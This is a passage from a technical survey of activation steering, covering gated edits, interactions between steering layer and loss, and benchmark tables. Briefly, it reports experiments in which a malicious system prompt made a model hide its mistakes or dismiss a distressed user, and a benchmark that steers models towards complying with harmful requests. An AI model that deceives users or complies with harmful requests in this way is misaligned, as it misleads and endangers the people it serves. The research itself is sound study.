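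To represent harmful requests, they recorded activations on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, averaged them over the tokens of each prompt, and used the first principal component as c. They used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether the edit should act above or below that threshold. Once the condition holds, the edit acts for the rest of the reply. Users can also combine conditions, for instance to refuse requests that involve hate speech or adult content.

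In one example, when asked to name two countries that use the euro, a small Qwen model refused under constant steering but answered under CAST, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

### Correcting tokens below a boundary

CAST switches the edit on for the rest of a reply, whereas projection-based correction tests every token separately. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a linear probe to distinguish, for example, honest replies from dishonest ones. Its weights, scaled to length one, give the direction v, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m. If a token's projection ρ = h·v is at least m, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, one of two edits applies:

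Target: h' = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target edit moves every projection below the threshold m to the same value, s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for honest replies. The mirror edit, with α = 1, reflects the projection across the threshold. Suppose m is 2 and s is 5. A token at −1 moves to 5 under either edit. A token at 1.9 moves to 5 under the target edit but only to 2.1 under the mirror edit. Neither edit moves a token at 2.5, because it is already above the threshold.

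Herbster and colleagues tested these edits on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are larger than most models in steering research. They used a malicious system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to instruct the model to hide its mistake or dismiss a distressed user's feelings. They then steered the model towards honesty or compassion with the two edits or with constant addition along the same direction, choosing the layer and strength for each method.

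All three methods restored much of the wanted behaviour. On Llama, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores about 71 to 78. The gates mainly reduced side effects. Constant steering lowered Llama's scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, while the mirror edit preserved them best. Constant steering also caused the most repetition in long conversations, and the mirror edit the least. Over ten turns of steering towards compassion, coherence declined with constant steering but not with either gated edit.

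### Scaling the edit by a probability

A gate can also take values between off and on. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduce, can be combined with any edit T:

h' = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h), with g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and g(h) is a linear probe's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to unwanted text. If T adds αv, the formula simplifies to h' = h + g(h)αv, so a probability of 0.9 gives 90 per cent of the full strength.

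The researchers average the activations over each text and train a classifier for each edited layer on 32 toxic texts and 32 neutral ones. Because a classifier with thousands of inputs could separate 64 examples by chance, they first reduce each activation to five principal components. The neutral texts represent what steering should leave alone. They can differ from the texts that the vector steers towards, which matters if the goal is something narrow such as a refusal.

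The table gives the lowest toxicity, in per cent, that each method reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
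| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate reduced toxicity in all six comparisons, and it also improved LinEAS, which trains its edits at all layers together. CAST beat both constant methods on the two Qwen models but did much worse on Gemma. CAST also builds its vector differently, so the gate may not be the only reason for these differences.

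DSAS can use a stronger edit within these limits because it hardly changes the neutral text on which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured the side effects. Staying within the limits doesn't guarantee good writing where the gate is open. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the model continued the start of a fairy tale with text about programming under constant steering, but continued the tale itself with DSAS. When the prompt described a monkey eating bananas, however, the model with DSAS wrote that the monkey lives in a text file.

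### Gating single coordinates

Even when a gate limits the edit to certain tokens, the edit changes every coordinate of the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates for each coordinate d:

h'_d = h_d + α g(h) k_d r_d(h) v_d

Here g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and k_d and r_d are each 0 or 1. The value of k_d is fixed in advance and depends on whether the coordinate separates unwanted text from wanted text. Let A_d be the probability that the coordinate is larger in a random unwanted example than in a random wanted one. A coordinate that contains no information has A_d = ½, and estimates from N₁ unwanted and N₂ wanted examples would then vary with a standard deviation of

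σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12N₁N₂))

The gate k_d is 1 if A_d is more than 7σ₀ away from ½. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the coordinate passes if A_d is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The other gate, r_d, depends on the current activation. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one normal distribution to the coordinate's values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text, and set r_d to 1 if the current value is more probable under the unwanted-text distribution. If the unwanted values average 2, the wanted values average 0, and both have the same spread, the edit changes the coordinate only when its value is above 1. The set of edited coordinates therefore differs between tokens, so the edit no longer has a fixed direction.

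They tested GAPS under similar limits on perplexity and MMLU, this time using the probability of the correct MMLU answer. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations:

| Model | Unsteered | CAST | CAST with GAPS | DSAS | DSAS with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

CAST and DSAS alone already had lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. Most of the further gain comes from r_d. On Qwen with DSAS, r_d without k_d reduced toxicity to 1.9 per cent, lower than with both. On Gemma, GAPS reduced toxicity to 0.5 per cent at best, but used more of the permitted increase in perplexity, reaching 16.5 compared with 15.8 for DSAS alone. GAPS also helped to remove concepts such as football from the text, again with larger gains on Gemma than on Qwen.

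### Steering tokens at random

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, ask how much of the effect remains if chance determines which tokens to steer. They combine the decoder vectors of several SAE features into one direction v and use

h' = h + mₜαv, with mₜ = 1 with probability p, and mₜ = 0 otherwise

with a new random draw for each token. They set α for constant steering, where p is 1, and then kept it fixed while lowering p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity. For making the text more fearful or sad, steering 70 per cent of the tokens achieved more than 75 per cent of the full gain, which may be little better than proportional. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition fell as p fell.

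But lowering p also makes the total edit smaller. The average edit per token is pαv, the same as in constant steering with strength pα. If steering every token at half strength works as well as steering half the tokens at full strength, the gaps between edits don't explain the benefit. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best α rises as p falls, as one would expect if the total amount of steering matters most.

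Another version makes a single random draw for each text and steers either all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none of them. For fear on Llama, at p = 0.5, steering random tokens gave about twice the gain of steering the first 32 this way. Part of this difference arises because the all-or-none version leaves half the texts unsteered.

### Detectors and their errors

Projection-based correction and DSAS both need a trained classifier. So does SafeSwitch, which uses a safety probe to switch on refusal steering, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). CAST needs labelled prompts and a search for its threshold, but no gradient training. The two gates that GAPS adds need only statistics of the recorded activations, although every test combined them with CAST or DSAS. Random gating needs no detector, but it steers harmless prompts as often as harmful ones.

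If a detector misses text that needs steering, the model behaves as if unsteered. This may have happened with CAST on Gemma-2-2B, where toxicity fell only from 18.5 to 14.1 per cent while perplexity and MMLU accuracy barely changed. However, these results could also come from an edit that was too weak, even if the detector triggered when it should have.

A detector can also respond to harmless text, which brings back the side effects of constant steering. On Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues found that neutral text often lies below or near the honesty boundary. The target edit moves any token below the boundary to the honest value, and reduced the model's general abilities. The mirror edit hardly moves tokens just below the boundary, so a badly placed threshold does less harm.

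If the DSAS classifier can't distinguish toxic text from neutral text, its output stays near 0.5, so it steers all text at roughly half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this as an advantage over failing completely. A classifier that is confidently wrong would do more harm, because it would steer neutral text strongly and leave toxic text unsteered.

Training the gate together with the edit can fail in a different way. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained both to make toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones, the gate stayed close to 1 everywhere because the loss didn't penalise edits to neutral text. They fixed this by adding the average squared change in neutral activations to the loss. PSR's learned gate doesn't need such a term because its training data include many tokens where the target edit is close to zero.

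GAPS assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common, so it may edit too many coordinates when most text is harmless. A coordinate whose averages for wanted and unwanted text are one standard deviation apart easily passes the fixed test, yet about 31 per cent of its values in harmless text fall on the unwanted side of the midpoint. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a lower probability of unwanted text when most text is harmless, but leave how to choose it to future work.

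## Can direction, site and loss be chosen independently?

Most experiments change one part of a steering method and keep the rest fixed. Anyone who combines the best direction from one experiment with the best site from another and the best loss from a third assumes that the ranking of options for each part doesn't depend on the other parts. A short calculation shows when that assumption fails.

### The effect of a small edit

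Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activation h at site s. Each coordinate of g is the rate at which L rises as that coordinate of h increases. For a small edit,

L(h + αv) ≈ L(h) + α g·v

so the loss falls by about −α g·v. The gradient differs between sites and between losses, and the formula multiplies it by the direction, so the best site depends on both v and L. Attribution patching uses the same approximation, with the difference between two recorded activations in place of αv.

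Suppose there are two possible sites, A and B, and activations have two coordinates. The table gives the negative gradient, −g, under two losses, and the drop in loss for two directions at α = 1:

| Loss and site | Negative gradient | Drop with v = (1, 0) | Drop with v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 1, site A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Loss 1, site B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Loss 2, site A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
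| Loss 2, site B | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Under loss 1, the direction (1, 0) works better at A and (0, 1) works better at B. Under loss 2, (1, 0) works better at B. Choosing one part at a time can also miss the best combination. Someone who starts with (0, 1) under loss 1 will choose B and get a drop of 2, although (1, 0) at A would give 3.

The best site still depends on the loss when the direction is trained. At any site, the best direction of length one points along −g and lowers the loss by α‖g‖. With α = 1, loss 1 falls by 3 at A and by √5 (about 2.24) at B, so A is the better site. Loss 2 falls by 1 at A and by 2.24 at B, so B is better.

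The choices are independent if the gradients at all sites are parallel. With negative gradients of (3, 0) at A and (2, 0) at B, A is better for every direction that lowers the loss. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream may nearly meet this condition. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the gradient before a layer equals the gradient after it plus a term for the effect that passes through the layer. If that term is small, the two gradients are nearly parallel.

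For larger edits, the drop in loss also depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Suppose curvature reduces the drop by α² at A and has no effect at B. Under loss 1 with direction (1, 0), the drop is then 3α − α² at A and α at B. A gives the larger drop at α = 1 (2 versus 1), the two sites are equal at α = 2, and B gives the larger drop at α = 3 (3 versus 0). The best site therefore depends on the strength α as well.

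In real models, g also differs between prompts and tokens, so a fixed v can follow only its average. Reversals occur in practice. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that heads chosen by activation patching worked better than heads chosen by probes with some kinds of steering and worse with others.

### Fixing one part before the others

Some researchers search over two parts together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) computes a separate difference in means at each layer, from prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion. It then chooses the layer and strength as a pair, by how much the edit raises the score of the correct answer relative to the suggested one. The strength can be negative, so this search also determines whether to add or subtract the vector.

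Testing at a single layer is riskier because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, it can make steering look unreliable even if a strong intervention exists elsewhere. In the example above, testing (0, 1) only at A would show no effect under either loss.

A vector can work at a layer other than the one it came from. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and got better results by applying them at layer 33. But the researchers chose layer 33 after seeing results, partly because it showed more clearly how the model resists steering, which was their subject. The result is therefore weak evidence that layer 33 is the best place to use such directions.

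The direction can also come from averages, with only the strength learned from a loss. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) fixes a difference in means at each layer and trains a gate that sets the strength from the current activation. The training objective is the language-modelling loss plus a term that keeps the gates from shrinking towards zero. This needs little training data, but it limits how far training can reduce the loss. To first order, changing the strength uses only the component of −g along v. For example, no strength makes the direction (0, 1) useful at site A.

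### Two losses and two placements

The clearest test of whether loss and site interact comes from Bao and colleagues, who trained vectors with two losses for two placements in the same layer. One placement covers every token, and the other covers the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They trained the strength together with the direction in all four combinations. The interaction in the last column is the gain from changing both loss and placement, minus the sum of the gains from changing each alone:

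| Model | Language-modelling loss, every token | Language-modelling loss, four tokens | Preference loss, every token | Preference loss, four tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.803 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.821 | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.905 | −0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.919 | 1.049 | 0.982 | 1.102 | −0.010 |

On Gemma-2-2B, for example, changing the loss alone adds 0.033 to the overall score and changing the placement alone adds 0.022. Changing both adds 0.067, which is 0.012 more than the sum of the separate gains. On all three models, the preference loss scores higher at both placements, and the four-token placement scores higher under both losses. Someone could therefore have found the best of the four combinations by comparing the losses at one placement and the placements under one loss.

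Interactions of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 are small, but the experiment couldn't have detected even much larger ones. Scores varied widely between concepts, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.40. If the four averages for a model were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.03 on the Gemma models (500 concepts) and 0.07 on Qwen (100 concepts). The true standard error may be smaller because all four averages use the same concepts. Even so, an interaction as large as the whole effect of the loss could have gone unnoticed on the Gemma models.

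Bao and colleagues also used three concepts to tune the training settings separately for each combination. Across the four combinations, the learning rate for the strength ranged from 0.1 to 20 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.01 to 10 on Qwen. The result therefore supports choosing loss and placement separately only if one then retunes the training settings and fits a new vector.

The two losses are also fairly similar, since both depend on the probabilities of existing replies. Less similar losses can interact strongly with the site. In Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench results for Gemma-2-2B, the better loss depended on whether they edited one layer or all of them. Editing all layers instead of one raised the overall score by 0.07 with the language-modelling loss and by 0.50 with squared error on the activations. For Gemma-2-9B, the same loss was better in both cases.

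### Training the strength with the direction

The largest effect in this set of results comes from the choice of α during training, not from the loss or the placement. Vectors trained with the language-modelling loss scored below 0.1 on both Gemma models when α stayed at 1 during training, instead of above 0.7.

This is puzzling at first, because addition uses only the product αv. If α stays at 1, v could simply grow. The reason for training both lies in the optimiser, Adam, which rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly its learning rate at every step, however large or small its gradient is. One step changes the edit by

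Δ(αv) = v Δα + α Δv + Δα Δv

Bao and colleagues ask how to keep all three terms at a useful size as the model's width n, the number of coordinates in an activation, grows. They assume that the activation's own coordinates stay about the same size. Their analysis shows that if one of the two learning rates grows with n, the other has to shrink in proportion. Neither α nor v should start out on a larger scale than its learning rate. They therefore use

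v₀ with coordinates of about √(λ/n), and α₀ = β√n

where λ and β are constants to be tuned. The learning rate for v scales with 1/√n and the one for α with √n.

With n = 2,500, λ = 1 and β = 2, the coordinates of v start at about 0.02 and α starts at 100, so the edit's coordinates start at about 2. With the same v but α = 1, they would start at about 0.02. Such a small initial edit may help explain the near-zero scores, though other training settings may also have differed.

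In a search over training settings, concept ratings were highest when β was above 1 and α had a higher learning rate than v, which is consistent with the main prediction. The best settings also depended on the placement. A longer initial v raised the ratings of prompt-only vectors across most of the search, but it didn't improve vectors that act on every token.

Training with too much steering strength also lowers scores. When Bao and colleagues drew the strength α at random from values between 20 and 200, vectors for Qwen scored 0.798 with the language-modelling loss and 0.947 with the preference loss. With values from 60 to 600, the scores were about 0.406 and 0.555. Both scores fell by about 0.39, so the preference loss kept its lead of about 0.15. The lower scores come from tuning runs, which may not have covered the same 100 concepts. If the scores are comparable, the range of strengths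 affected them more than twice as much as the choice of loss did.

### Different placements, different directions

The two placements may need different vectors, even though the interaction in the scores is small. Bao and colleagues compared the trained vectors by their cosine. Vectors for different placements had cosines below 0.25, whichever losses produced them, while vectors trained with different losses for the same placement had cosines above 0.50. Both sets of cosines tended to be lower in larger models.

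Two random vectors with 2,000 coordinates typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the placements probably share something. But the first-order formula suggests that a vector is much less effective when moved to another placement. If the best direction is along −g, the drop in loss from any other vector of the same length is proportional to its cosine with −g. A vector with a cosine of 0.25 would give a quarter of the best drop, and one with a cosine of 0.50 would give half. These fractions are rough, since trained vectors needn't lie along −g and the edits aren't small.

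Bao and colleagues conclude that existing vectors, including difference-in-means vectors, can't simply be moved from every token to a few prompt tokens. The direction depends strongly on the placement and less on which of these two losses trained it. A low cosine alone doesn't show how badly a vector steers, so a direct test would move each trained vector to the other placement and search for a new strength there.

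### Layers and rotation in Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, vary the layers and the intervention rule. Their method uses one direction for the whole network. They compute a difference in means at every layer and keep the one that has the highest average cosine with the others. They then steer only the layers where the averages of the positives and negatives fall on opposite sides of zero along this direction:

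(μ₊·v)(μ₋·v) < 0

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two average activations. If the averages lie at 2 and −1 along v, the product is −2 and the method steers the layer. If they lie at 5 and 2, the product is 10 and it skips the layer, although the gap is 3 in both cases. Since the test uses v, a new direction can also change the set of layers.

The method rotates activations within a plane that contains v. Angular Steering, a 2025 method by Vu and Nguyen, gives the part of each activation in the plane a fixed angle θ. Dang and Ngo instead turn that part by θ from wherever it is. They tested both rules on refusal, with a classifier judging whether steering had changed the model's responses as intended. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

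| Model | Turn by θ, random half of layers | Turn by θ, all layers | Turn by θ, selected layers | Fixed angle, selected layers | Fixed angle, all layers, at its own best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 30.8 | 74.0 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 54.8 | 84.6 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.9 | 27.9 | 68.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

With the new rule, steering only the selected layers adds 30 to 43 percentage points compared with steering all layers. Steering a random half of the layers does almost nothing, so the gain doesn't come just from steering fewer layers. With the fixed-angle rule on Qwen2.5-3B, steering the selected layers does far worse than steering all layers. The angle also changed, so the apparent strong interaction between layers and rule may be partly due to the angle. The first four columns use the angle that works best for the new rule on the selected layers,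 which favours Dang and Ngo's full method. Other layers and the fixed-angle rule might need a different angle.

Both rules preserve the length of the activation, although Dang and Ngo claim that the fixed-angle rule changes it and that this is how the rules differ. Their proof shows only that the fixed-angle rule can change an activation when θ is zero. Suppose the part of the activation in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5. At θ = 0, the fixed-angle rule moves it to (5, 0), and Dang and Ngo's rule leaves it at (3, 4). At θ = 90°, the fixed-angle rule gives (0, 5) and theirs gives (−4, 3). All of these have length 5, and neither rule changes the rest of the activation, which is perpendicular to the plane.

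In this experiment, θ is the activation's final angle under the fixed-angle rule, but under the new rule it is how far the activation turns. The same θ can therefore produce different edits, so the comparison can't show which rule is better when each is at its best setting.

### Equal strengths, unequal edits

Ordinary addition has a similar problem. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate an edit into a change of angle and a change of length. Let r be the length of the activation, u the steering direction scaled to length one, and c the cosine between the activation and u. After adding αu, the length and the cosine are

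r' = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

c' = (rc + α) / r'

Suppose c = 0 and α = 10. An activation of length 10 ends up with a cosine of 0.71 and becomes 41 per cent longer, while one of length 100 ends up with a cosine of 0.10 and becomes only 0.5 per cent longer. Activations tend to grow with depth, so comparing layers at the same α usually means comparing strong edits in early layers with weak edits in late ones. A ranking of layers at equal α could therefore differ from a ranking at equal angles.

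To control the two changes separately, Aparin and Gaintseva use

h' = βr(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

where w is the direction of the part of the activation that is perpendicular to u. Here γ sets the final cosine, and β scales the length. They tested this and other rules at one layer, three quarters of the way through each of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets covered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

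Probes for these concepts were almost as accurate on activations scaled to length one as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance, so the concepts are mainly in the direction of the activation. But length still affected the quality of the text. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while the concept measures changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

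Preserving length exactly is therefore not always best, at least for strong edits at this layer. Addition with a separate α for each token, chosen to reach the same cosine, also gave lower perplexity than the length-preserving rule did. For an activation that starts perpendicular to u, this addition increases the length by 40 per cent at γ = 0.7. But the effect of preserving length depends on how one sets the strength. When α was the same for every token, restoring the original length after the addition made little difference.

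Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. At γ = 0.7, the part of a perpendicular activation that doesn't represent the concept shrinks to 71 per cent of its size, and β = 1.2 raises this to 86 per cent. The explanation is uncertain because these models rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP component, which removes differences in length. Length still matters when later layers add their outputs to the stream, because the same output turns a longer vector less.

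### Edits much larger than natural changes

Effective steering vectors can go far beyond the small changes that a gradient describes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measures how far, using function vectors. A function vector averages the outputs of attention heads that help with a task over prompts containing correct worked examples. The paper tests a Qwen model on changing verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish.

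They steered the models on prompts with shuffled examples, where "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". The natural change is the difference between the final-token activations on the correct and shuffled versions of a prompt. At the chosen layer, its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The vectors that steered well were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22).

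The researchers scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's final-token activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
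| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

A site that responds poorly to a natural change in activation can still work well for a much larger edit. At one layer, inserting the correct activation did almost nothing, but a large vector worked well. Choosing the site by activation patching at the last token would therefore have ruled out both layers.

The weak effect at natural size is compatible with the first-order formula holding at full strength. If the effect were exactly proportional to α, making the Qwen vector 77 times shorter would reduce its score from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues found. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, about twice the measured 0.017, so the full-strength vector worked better than expected from scaling up the small one's effect. Two strengths per model can't show how the effect changes in between, and the results cover one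 task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

How much the direction mattered at these sizes also differed between the models. Shih and colleagues rescaled other directions, including one made for a different task, to the length of the function vector. In Llama, these scored between −0.316 and 0.085, far below the function vector's 0.824. In Qwen, at the layer and strength used for this comparison, a random direction scored 0.175, but the other three, including the one made for a different task, scored 0.612 to 0.665, all above the function vector's 0.544.

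## Which combinations have been tried, and how do they compare?

Researchers have tested only a small share of the possible combinations of direction, site criterion and loss. The table below lists these parts for 17 methods, along with the intervention rule and how each method sets its strength.

*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with flow-based activation steering (FLAS), but moves the activation in several small steps. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes weights instead of activations and uses a steering vector to decide which weights to change.

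| Method | Direction | Site criterion | Surrogate loss | Rule and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | difference in means | search over layers | none | addition; α by search |
| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | difference in means or probe weights | heads with the most accurate probes | cross-entropy, for the probes only | addition; α by search |
| Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), untrained vectors | mean or difference in means | heads ranked by patching, attribution patching or knockouts | difference in log-probability, for the ranking only | addition or overwriting; α by search |
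| GCM, ReFT vectors | from a trained ReFT module | the same three rankings | difference in log-probability for the ranking; ReFT's training loss for the vector | addition; α by search |
| TopoSteer | difference in means | layers where the differences spread most | none | addition; α = 1 |
| LocUS | difference in means | heads that write the concept's words | none | addition, limited to the directions of those words |
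| Steer2Edit | difference in means | heads and neurons whose average output aligns with v | none | weight change; strength from the alignment and a budget |
| SAE feature with output score | decoder vector | the feature's own layer | none for the behaviour | addition or clamping; α by search |
| ReFT-r1 | trained | fixed layer | language-modelling loss plus sparsity penalty | addition; size from detection scores and α |
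| RePS | trained | fixed layer | preference loss | addition or removal; α sampled in training, then searched |
| Prompt-only vectors | trained | fixed layer, four prompt tokens | language-modelling or preference loss | addition; α trained |
| PSR | trained | one fixed layer or all layers | squared error on prompted activations | addition; a gate scales α for each token |
| K-Steering | classifier gradient, different for each activation | fixed layer | classifier logits | gradient steps; α by search |
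| Policy Gradient Steering | average gradient | fixed layers | reward | addition; α from a divergence limit |
| Activation scaling | none | trained multipliers with a sparsity penalty | margin between two answers, plus penalties | multiplication; trained |
| HyperSteer | output of a second network | fixed layer | language-modelling loss | addition; the network also sets the length |
| FLAS | output of a second network at each step | fixed layer | language-modelling loss plus diversity penalty | several steps; total time T sets the strength |

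Methods that score heads, neurons or layers nearly always steer with a mean or a difference in means. Methods that train a direction nearly always act at layers chosen in advance. GCM with ReFT vectors is the only entry that combines a score for sites with a trained vector. Activation scaling trains its sites but has no separate direction.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that most research is about how to build the vector, and much less is about where to add it. But researchers have combined averages with causal tests for some years. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes replacing one head's output at a time with its average from correct prompts, then keeping the ten heads for which this most raises the probability of the right answer.

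### Directions and losses on AxBench

AxBench compares directions and losses while holding the layer fixed. It tests each method on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, with ten instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini rates the answers. In a check on this judge, five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves.

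The table gives overall scores for edits at layer 20. Jin and colleagues collected most of these scores from earlier papers. A method that trains a new vector for each concept has no score on concepts absent from its training data.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B, unseen concepts | Gemma-2-9B, unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |
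| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | – | – |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 | – | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.132 | 0.186 | – | – |

RePS, ReFT-r1 and the difference in means all add one vector at the same layer. RePS scores about three times as high as the difference in means, and ReFT-r1 two to three times as high. The size of these gaps depends on the layer. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the published scores are 0.297 for the difference in means and 0.756 for RePS. At layer 20, the score for the difference in means is 40 per cent lower and the score for RePS is 20 per cent lower.

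HyperSteer uses the same layer as ReFT-r1 and most of the same loss, but it generates its vector with a second network. This network starts as a copy of the steered model without the later layers. It takes a description as input, such as a request for C++ syntax, and a small MLP turns the network's last activation into a vector. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 descriptions.

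The simplest version, in which the vector depends only on the description, scored 0.512 on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as ReFT-r1. The best version also reads the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so one concept gets a different vector for each prompt, and it scored 0.742. On this model, the gain comes from adapting the vector to the prompt or from the extra parameters that do the adapting. On Gemma-2-9B, the simplest version scored 0.751, against 0.630 for ReFT-r1, and the best version scored 1.091.

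The researchers also changed the loss in the simplest version and kept the rest. Instead of making target replies probable, they trained the network to reproduce the ReFT-r1 vector v* for each concept:

L = 1 − cos(v, v*) + ‖v − v*‖²

On ten concepts, the new loss scored 0.511 for concepts in the training data and 0.375 for unseen ones, compared with 0.517 and 0.340 for the other loss. Ten concepts are too few to separate such close scores. The ReFT-r1 vectors were themselves trained with the language-modelling loss, so both versions depend on it.

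### Several steps instead of one vector

FLAS replaces the single addition with N small moves:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here c is the concept description, and T, which Jin and colleagues call the flow time, acts as the strength. If v were a constant vector, the moves would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering. In FLAS, the second network recomputes v from the current activation at each step, so the path can curve and each token follows its own. Training draws T at random between 0.5 and 2. The loss is the language-modelling loss plus 0.1 times the average cosine between the moves for different concepts. The added term discourages the network from treating all concepts alike.

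Jin and colleagues retrained FLAS with one part changed at a time and tested it on unseen concepts in Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Three steps at layer 20 | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| Layer 15 | 0.946 |
| Layer 10 | 1.044 |

Even with one step, FLAS scores well above HyperSteer's 0.608, so the curved path explains less than half of its lead. The layer results are useful because few studies retrain a learned edit at more than one layer. Layers 10 and 20 don't differ significantly, but layer 15 is significantly worse than layer 20. This dip is odd and could come from chance differences between training runs, which the confidence intervals don't cover.

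The results also depend on the amount of training data. FLAS overtook prompting on Gemma-2-2B somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, and the main results use 16,000. On Gemma-2-9B, its lead over prompting on unseen concepts is only 0.022. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. PSR at all layers also beat prompting on both models in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, but it must be trained separately for every concept.

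### Training-free parts in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues built five training-free methods from the same software components and used the same search to choose the layer for each. The ICML 2026 version of their benchmark, SteeringSafety, covers Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model to comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets.

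Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the target datasets:

effectiveness = average of (y' − y) / (1 − y)

where y and y' are the scores before and after steering. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. Side effects, which the researchers call entanglement, are the typical size of the changes on all other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (y' − y)²)

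This treats an improvement in an unrelated behaviour as a side effect too. The five methods differ in these parts:

| Method | Direction | Rule and sites |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | difference in means | sets the component along v to the negatives' average; one layer, all tokens |
| DIM | difference in means | removes the component along v; all layers and tokens |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | difference in means from A/B questions | addition; one layer, tokens after the instruction |
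| PCA | first principal component | addition; one layer, all tokens |
| LAT | principal component of random differences | addition; all tokens, several layers up to the chosen one |

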